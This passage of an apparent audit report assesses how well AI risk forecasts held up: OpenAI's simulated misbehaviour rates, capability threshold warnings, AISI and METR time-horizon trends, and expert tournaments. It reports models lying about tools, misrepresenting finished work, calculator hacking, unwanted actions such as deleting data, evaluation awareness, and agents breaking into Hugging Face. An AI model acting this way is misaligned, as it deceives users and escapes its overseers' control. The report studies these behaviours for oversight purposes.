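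| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.96 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.05 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.23 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.37 |
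| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.46 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.49 |

The method did best at forecasting how often models lie about tools. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A forecast of no change would have been less than a third of the new rate.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

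The first hypothesis failed over all 20 behaviours. The simulation scored better than "no change" on 11 and worse on nine, and its average score was slightly worse. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.66. The median multiplicative errors, recalculated from the table, were also nearly the same, at 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for "no change".

The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates, on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 forecasts. This isn't strong evidence for the method, because most of the correlation comes from some behaviours always being far more common than others. A forecaster who knew only which behaviours are common and which are rare would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

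The team emphasises that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine others. It rightly argues that large changes matter most for decisions about release. But the team grouped the behaviours by how much their rates actually changed, so the "no change" forecast was bound to do badly on those with large changes.

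Before a release, a developer can see only how large a change the simulation predicts. For eight behaviours in the table, the forecast differs from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of these forecasts were closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change, and the other four were further away. So for this release, predictions of a large change were no more reliable than assuming no change, although one of the four successes was the important warning about tools.

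### Three versions of the result

The revised forecasts that the team registered in April covered the same behaviours, hypotheses and tests as the March ones. The p-values changed a good deal between the two versions, and again when the team corrected the two errors it had found after seeing the outcomes:

| Version | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
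| April forecasts, as registered | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team dates the first filing to 6 March and says that this was before the release. But the measurement period began on 12 March, which the study describes as seven days after the release, so the release would have been on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not affect the blinding, because the measurement period had not begun on either date.

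The first error was a typing mistake. The April registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's measured rate was 322.3, so the mistake made the "no change" forecast look much less accurate than it was. Correcting this number alone changed the simulation's average score from better than "no change" to worse. The second error was in the code for the challenging prompts, and fixing it made that baseline more accurate.

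The result against challenging prompts, p = 0.047, is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team rightly says that readers should not treat it as confirmatory. The researchers had a good reason to correct their analysis, and the correction was to their own disadvantage, but they already knew the results when they decided where to look for mistakes. They might not have looked as hard for a mistake that favoured the baseline. The margin is also thin, since two more of the 512 possible sign patterns would have taken the p-value above 0.05. The March forecasts, which are the closest to what OpenAI knew when it released the model, gave a p-value of 0.13.

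The result also depends heavily on three of the nine behaviours (non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism), which account for 97% of the simulation's net advantage. For two of these, GPT-5.4 had passed every challenging prompt, so the fitted line gave a rate close to zero. For example, it forecast 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, but the measured rate was 11.4. The test therefore mainly shows that prompts a model always passes are a poor guide to how often it will fail in real use.

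OpenAI's public announcement in June described the GPT-5.4 predictions as "pre-registered" but did not mention that the team had revised them after the release. Readers can learn about the revision only from the paper.

### Whether the forecasts were too low on average

The study contains no test for bias, but its published rates are enough to run one. The figures in this part were calculated for this report from the rounded rates in the table above.

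Twelve of the forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and one matched the measured rate. If an unbiased forecaster made 19 independent errors, at least 12 would fall on the same side 36% of the time, so the sign test gives no reason to suspect bias.

A test that uses the sizes of the errors gives a different answer. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, the average error over the 20 behaviours is:

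Mean log error = (1/20) × Σ ln(forecast ÷ measured) = −0.39

The forecasts were typically about a third too low, because an average log error of −0.39 means a typical ratio of forecast to outcome of e^−0.39 = 0.68. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.47 to 0.98. The log errors have a standard deviation of 0.80, so their average has a standard error of 0.80 ÷ √20 = 0.18. The average is 2.2 standard errors below zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.04 in a t-test. A sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.02.

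The tests give different results because the underestimates were much larger than the overestimates. All nine forecasts that missed by a factor of more than 1.5 were too low. The largest overestimate, for self-harm, was by a factor of 1.49. The sign test gives the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking the same weight as the 4% miss on lying about tools.

Even without calculator hacking, which is an extreme case, the forecasts are about 22% too low on average. The p-value barely changes, to 0.045, because the extreme error had also increased the spread, which made the average less certain.

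Both kinds of test treat the 20 errors as independent, but they are not, because all the forecasts came from the same simulation software, the same set of GPT-5.2 conversations, the same grading model and the same release. For example, if the software reproduced GPT-5.4's tools badly, that could have distorted several of the deception forecasts at once. If the average correlation between the errors were 0.1, the 20 forecasts would provide only as much information as about seven independent ones. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.36 to 1.28, which includes the value for no bias. The sign test's p-value of 0.36 would also be too low, because correlated errors fall on the same side more often than independent ones.

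The GPT-5.4 forecasts as a group were plainly too low, and no test is needed to show that. The tests are meant to assess whether the method would produce forecasts that are too low again, and one release is not enough to tell.

Eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low, compared with four of the other nine. This difference may be real, or it may be a chance pattern noticed only after looking at the 20 results.

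### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not work like the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the team ran an extra simulation after the release. They took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed the final replies, and had GPT-5.4 write them again. This simulation used the same model and user messages as the real conversations, so any gap between the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, or from chance.

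To measure the effect of the change in conversations, the team compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's. On a logarithmic scale, the two parts add up to the full error:

ln(forecast ÷ real) = ln(simulated on old conversations ÷ simulated on new) + ln(simulated on new ÷ real)

The parts can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

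Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation of the real product, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a slight difference between how its software and the live product generated replies, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should avoid the worst errors, but confirming this will require outcomes from later models.

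Tool use is harder to simulate because the results of a web search or a file edit depend on the state of the world at that moment, which the simulation cannot recreate exactly. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. It gave this model a copy of the code as it was at the time, the original session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. OpenAI then gave a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and used it to identify the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Random guessing would give 50%.

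The change in users' conversations caused smaller errors, but better software will not remove them. People bring new tasks to a more capable model, and world events or school terms also change what they ask. The team found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the change of model mattered more for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. The team had sampled from a long stretch of GPT-5.2's use and now thinks the most recent conversations might have worked better.

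### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't access ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older chats. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

These forecasts were less accurate than forecasts based on recent private data, but they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance (p = 0.0025). For most behaviours, the average error was below a factor of three. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to predict that a rate would double.

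Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not publish. The grader in the main study could read this reasoning when checking for deception. When the team hid it from the grader, the average forecast error for deceptive behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

WildChat may also be better for predicting the behaviour of OpenAI's models than that of other companies' models, since its users were talking to early versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. Such tests would also give auditors comparable forecasts from more than one company.

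### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two days after the team first saw the GPT-5.4 outcomes. OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies (56 per 100,000) would count as harassment. It called the method "still experimental" and admitted that its estimates sometimes contained "significant biases", which it had noticed when it simulated GPT-5.4 on that model's own conversations and the rates did not match the real ones. The card's text does not specify whether the estimates tended to be too high or too low, so readers cannot tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

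OpenAI was also suspicious of the simulation's forecast that fabricated facts would increase. It thought that its process for removing personal details from conversations might be causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

By the GPT-5.6 release in July, OpenAI had changed how it presented the forecasts. It simulated both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and reported the difference. Previously, it had compared a simulated rate for the new model with a real rate for the old one. Taking the difference between two simulations cancels out any fault that inflates or deflates both equally, but not a fault that affects only the new model, for which nobody yet has real data.

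OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to decide which differences were real. The test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same underlying rate. OpenAI accepted differences with a p-value below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, about two would pass by chance. OpenAI reported four significant changes, of which one or two could easily be false alarms: more sexual content, fewer bad replies about mental health, less hiding of uncertainty and less misrepresentation of finished work.

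The card also has a new chart, a funnel plot, that helps readers tell errors in the simulation from noise. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and plotted the multiplicative error for each behaviour against how common the behaviour was. A shaded funnel marks where 90% of the errors would fall if the simulation were perfect and only chance separated the two rates. The funnel is wide for rare behaviours and narrow for common ones. If the two samples contain K₁ and K₂ flagged replies, a standard approximation for its edge is:

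Largest error to expect from noise ≈ exp(1.645 × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂))

Suppose each sample has 200,000 replies (an invented figure). A behaviour that occurs at a rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce about ten flagged replies in each sample, and noise alone could easily cause an error of a factor of 2.1. At a rate of 200 per 100,000, each sample would have about 400 flagged replies, and an error above a factor of 1.12 would be suspicious.

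The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviours. OpenAI judged the errors for disallowed content mostly consistent with noise, but several errors in the second group fell outside the funnel. So the simulation still had faults in July, mainly with the second group, which had also produced the 21-fold error.

The funnel plot is a useful check on the simulation, but it does not audit a forecast. It compares an old model with itself on its own conversations, so it leaves out any error from changes in how people use the new model. It also cannot reveal a fault that appears only with the new model. For example, OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but after the failure with GPT-5.4, only a count from real conversations could show whether the behaviour had gone.

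OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to check the April forecasts fairly. For harassment, its April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000, and its July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so its July estimate for GPT-5.5 must also have been far below 56. Most of the drop between the two forecasts therefore came from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment.

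OpenAI promised to prioritise checking its earlier forecasts in future cards, and the July card contains one partial check against real use. OpenAI had simulated GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent for its own employees and found that it took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". This is encouraging, but outsiders can't score the check because OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison. Another limitation is that some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

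### GPT-6 Astra

The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. The model safety and alignment sections of its card don't forecast misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT or compare the July forecasts with what happened afterwards. OpenAI did publish a simulation of Astra as a coding agent for its own staff, which replayed 54,218 past tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

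A likelier problem is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. In 9.6% of the tasks, its reasoning showed some awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI repeated the comparison on the tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, and the reduction was 57%. This helps, but it cannot rule out that Astra recognised other tests without mentioning it. The judge model also found the simulation easier to detect than in the original study, mistaking Astra's simulated endings for the real ones 42.6% of the time. (OpenAI had switched to a newer judge, which may simply have been better at the task.)

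OpenAI found that models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored almost equally often in real and simulated sessions, and said this increased its confidence in the method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published on release day, reports that Astra received about half as many serious flags but does not mention the greater awareness of testing.

On 22 September, OpenAI added results for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. In a simulation of 50,319 tasks, it received 42 serious flags, 36% fewer than the 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same calculation, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 6% to 57%.

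An auditor could check both results as forecasts, because OpenAI monitors its employees' real sessions with a similar system. OpenAI would have to publish each model's rate of serious flags in real use, from the same version of the monitor. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in the tasks, since employees may give a more capable model harder work with more chances to overstep.

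## How well have labs and evaluators foreseen dangerous capabilities?

Between June 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI warned three times that its models were close to a capability threshold or might have passed one. Within three months of each warning, it was applying the stricter safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and staff at METR have tracked the length of task that AI agents can complete, which is easier to measure, and progress has mostly been faster than their trends suggested. But OpenAI's warnings are too vague to score, and the errors in the trends come from the same few models, so the record doesn't establish a lasting bias.

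Safety policies depend on forecasts of dangerous capabilities because developers often test for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind this approach. The dangerous ability must require the precursor, the gap in computing power between the two must be large enough for testers to notice the precursor first, and forecasts based on the tests must be accurate. An advance in algorithms could make those forecasts wrong.

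### OpenAI's advance warnings

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI said it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, the level below Critical in its safety policy. A model at this level could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI placed its models at the time, such as o3, below High. A month later it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August.

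This is a forecast, since "expect" implies a probability above one half. But OpenAI gave no date or probability, and it admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), OpenAI judged its new coding model to be below the High threshold for hacking but expected models to cross it "in the near future". *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) gave some evidence for this forecast. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach" High.

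OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* also put its model below High and repeated the November forecast word for word, so an auditor should count the two statements as one forecast. On 5 February 2026, 79 days after the first statement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The forecast was right if "near future" meant within three months, but too early if it meant within two.

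OpenAI had forecast that models would cross the High threshold, but in February it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had done so. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. Even perfect scores on OpenAI's three hacking tests would not have shown that the model had crossed the threshold, because OpenAI had said in November that excelling on all three was necessary but not sufficient for High.

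OpenAI also described the High threshold in two ways within about three weeks. In November, a High model was one that removed bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In December, a model only had to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting an attack is easier than automating one, so a model could meet the December description but not the November one.

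The third warning concerned the Critical level. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of this level because, in testing, it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. 29 days later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, two days before release, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical.

This is the firmest of the three outcomes, because OpenAI said it believed the model met the threshold and described its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it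 also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

However, the 7 August warning was the least like a forecast, because OpenAI had already tested Astra and was unsure how to interpret the results rather than what a future model would do. The warning gave outsiders 25 days' notice of the declaration.

The July judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol is also open to doubt, because OpenAI's agents, including Sol, broke into Hugging Face that month. One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI still rated Sol as High rather than Critical in August. Whether the break-in contradicts that rating depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and the attack was novel, and OpenAI applies its own definitions of both terms.

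### Whether "cannot rule out" is a forecast

Someone who buys fire insurance is not predicting a fire. In the same way, a company can reasonably tighten security against a danger it thinks unlikely. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth having when the probability p of the danger satisfies:

p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of acting, the company should act at any probability above 5%. It might issue 20 warnings on this basis and be right about only one or two. An auditor who counted the rest as errors would be penalizing it for reasonable caution. In February, OpenAI called its approach precautionary, which fits this account well.

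But taking a precaution implies that the company puts the probability of danger above some cutoff. If the company published its cutoff, an auditor could check over many warnings whether the danger was real at least that often. Deciding not to take precautions implies a probability below the cutoff, and mistakenly skipping precautions is more dangerous than taking unneeded ones. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not High and that GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical, and later evidence could refute both judgements.

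Readers may also mistake a precaution for a forecast. In its December post, OpenAI said only that each new model "could reach" High. Axios changed this to "likely" in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.2-Codex then fell short of High, which counts against the headline but not OpenAI's wording.

The fairest approach is to score a company's statements about what it expects, and to list separately what it could not rule out and how it responded. OpenAI could easily have made a better forecast from the data it had, such as a 70% chance that its next coding model would score above 90% on the same capture-the-flag challenges.

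### Anthropic's rulings

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, with higher numbers meaning stricter protection. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 standard before it had determined whether the model needed it. According to the copy of its announcement on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic needed to study the model in more detail to determine its level of risk, and models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. Acting early also made the release simpler and let the company improve its safeguards through experience.

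The announcement contained two firmer claims, that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need ASL-3. These claims are better suited to an audit because a convincing demonstration of the relevant ability would refute them. But they concern models that already existed, so they do not show how well Anthropic foresaw the abilities of later ones.

For later models, Anthropic moved towards assessing the risk without waiting for a clear result. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, but it did not forecast what those reports would find. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

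Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a critic argues that Anthropic's original policy put any model that scored 50% on its tests of autonomous replication and adaptation at ASL-3, with no room for the company's judgement. These tests measure whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Someone writing as a member of the company replies that the "yellow line" in its report on Claude 3 Opus was just another name for the threshold, and mentions that Anthropic had since updated its autonomy test. Anyone scoring an old forecast that a Claude model would cross the threshold would first have to decide which test and which reading of the policy to use.

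### How AISI's trend became a forecast

AISI measures a model's cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task that it can complete with a given reliability. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time:

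H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The models may be more capable than these results suggest, because AISI limited how much text they could process in each attempt.

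AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve summarises past models and becomes a forecast only when someone extrapolates it. Readers have good reason to do so, because AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare. It is therefore fair to test how well the trend predicted later models, but not to treat a miss as a broken promise. The February estimate was internal, and AISI published it after both models had exceeded it, so outsiders must rely on AISI for its date.

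AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check measures how much the average trend depends on any single model. Doubling times in that range imply that horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 over six months, but a margin of error for the forecast would also have to account for how far the next model might be from the trend.

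For that, a forecaster needs a prediction interval. If y is the horizon on a logarithmic scale, counted in doublings, the usual formula for a straight-line trend is:

Prediction interval = ŷ ± c × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here ŷ is the trend's value on the forecast date x, s is the typical distance of past models from the trend, and n is the number of those models. Their release dates are xᵢ, with an average of x̄. The multiplier c depends on the confidence level and n. The 1 under the square root accounts for the next model's distance from the trend, and the last term widens the interval for forecasts further ahead.

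As an invented example, suppose six models came out three months apart, their typical distance from the trend line was half a doubling, and the trend gives 60 minutes for a model released six months after the last one. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, and the interval runs from about 14 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes. Without the 1 in the formula, the interval would run from 20 minutes to 3 hours and would cover only the uncertainty about the trend line itself.

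Even the wider interval assumes that the trend continues. AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. METR's original data on software tasks showed a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already warned that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend.

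### METR's upper bound

In November 2025, METR published a forecast that allowed for uncertainty in the growth rate. It had measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon (the length of software task the model completes half the time) at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The result was consistent with the time horizon doubling every 7 months or every 4 months, so it could not show which trend was right.

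METR then repeatedly resampled its data to obtain a range of plausible growth rates and starting points for OpenAI's models. It projected each combination forward, moving the start back 60 days in case OpenAI had used equally capable models internally before release. For April 2026, 97.5% of the projections were at or below 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR called this a worst case, assuming no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

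METR concluded from this bound that OpenAI's models were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast within six months, or to be able to survive independently of humans. It limited both conclusions to "on-trend" agents, so a sudden jump in ability would fall outside the forecast and not count as an error. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the report before publication.

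METR's tests could barely measure a horizon as long as its upper bound. To estimate the tests' ceiling roughly, METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This gave a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some possibly faulty tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR has since changed how it measures time horizons, so auditors can't compare later measurements directly with the November bound. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

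METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added this notice on 8 May 2026, along with an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At that time it had no results for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. But if the strongest models are also the hardest to measure, forecasts that were too low will look more accurate than they were.

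### Forecasts by METR's staff

In late 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. These averages imply a median of about 22 hours. The result for Mythos Preview suggests that the horizon has passed 16 hours, but the current tasks cannot show whether it has passed 32. The staff had foreseen this problem and gave an average probability of only about 60% that METR would be able to report a comparable figure.

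Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her own forecast on 14 January 2026, which she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon measured by then was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

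In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She did not take METR's estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software-engineering tasks at least some of the time.

Her January forecast is still open, and 12 hours is below the bottom of her range, but she changed her mind because of the pace. The increase from 5 to 12 hours in the two and a half months between the two models is a doubling about every two months, while her median required one only about every six. Most of her range is above 16 hours, so METR may never be able to determine whether the outcome was inside it.

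### Whether the record shows a bias

| Forecast | What it predicted | Lead time | Outcome | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Upcoming models will reach High in biology | 1 month | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Models will cross High in cyber "in the near future" | 79 days | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, without definitive evidence | OpenAI |
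| OpenAI, August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cyber | 25 days | OpenAI declared it Critical | OpenAI |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber horizon doubles every 8 months, if read as a forecast | About 5 months | Too slow | AISI |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, if read as a forecast | About 2 months | Too slow | AISI |
| METR, November 2025 | OpenAI's models stay below 13 hours 25 minutes to April 2026 | 5 months | No clean test, because METR changed its tasks | METR |
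| METR staff poll, late 2025 | 68% chance of more than 16 hours in 2026, 29% of more than 32 | About a year | First apparently happened, second not measurable | METR |
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Median of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Nearly a year | Still open, probably too low | METR |

The three clearest errors all seem to have underestimated progress. Both of AISI's trends were too slow, and Cotra's forecast probably was too. Three underestimates would be weak evidence of bias even if they were independent. They aren't, because AISI and METR measure related skills in similar ways, and the models that exceeded expectations all came out between February and April 2026. A single acceleration in that period could explain all three errors.

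An audit partway through the year is also more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. Apart from corrections, the record for the longest time horizon can only rise, so an auditor may learn as early as February that a forecast for December was too low, but cannot learn that it was too high until the year is over. Cotra, for example, could see within weeks that her forecast was probably too low.

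OpenAI's three warnings are too vague to help decide the question, even though stricter safeguards followed each time.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, when the measured pace was about 65% of what it predicted. AISI's trends and probably Cotra's forecast were too slow for 2026. These errors look more like forecasters missing changes of pace than a consistent bias in one direction.

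## How accurate have expert panels and superforecasters been?

Expert panels and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI models would score on tests. But in two randomised trials of how much AI helps people with practical work, forecasters overestimated the help. Very few forecasts of actual harm have resolved, and those few provide little evidence about accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

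The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, rewarded its 169 superforecasters and experts for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. The 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025 were on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups:

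| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
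| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate on these four outcomes, but across all resolved questions the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the reason may be that the experts expected faster technological progress in general. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. This optimism would have made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate,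 so an auditor who looked at only one subject would misjudge which group forecasts better.

Individual participants' forecasts were less accurate than both a forecast of no change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change forecast, but they were not more accurate than the trend forecast.

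The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results gave no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

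Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If it were one third (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as about 0.17. With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction, so a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

### How unlikely the four AI results were together

If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that all four had this chance of happening:

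0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

An auditor who reported this number would overstate the case against the superforecasters' view of AI, making it seem almost impossible to defend. The outcomes were closely linked, because a general improvement in language models raises scores on all of these tests. The joint probability could be at most 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which was the probability of the least likely outcome, a gold medal. It would be that high if a gold medal could come only when the other three results also happened.

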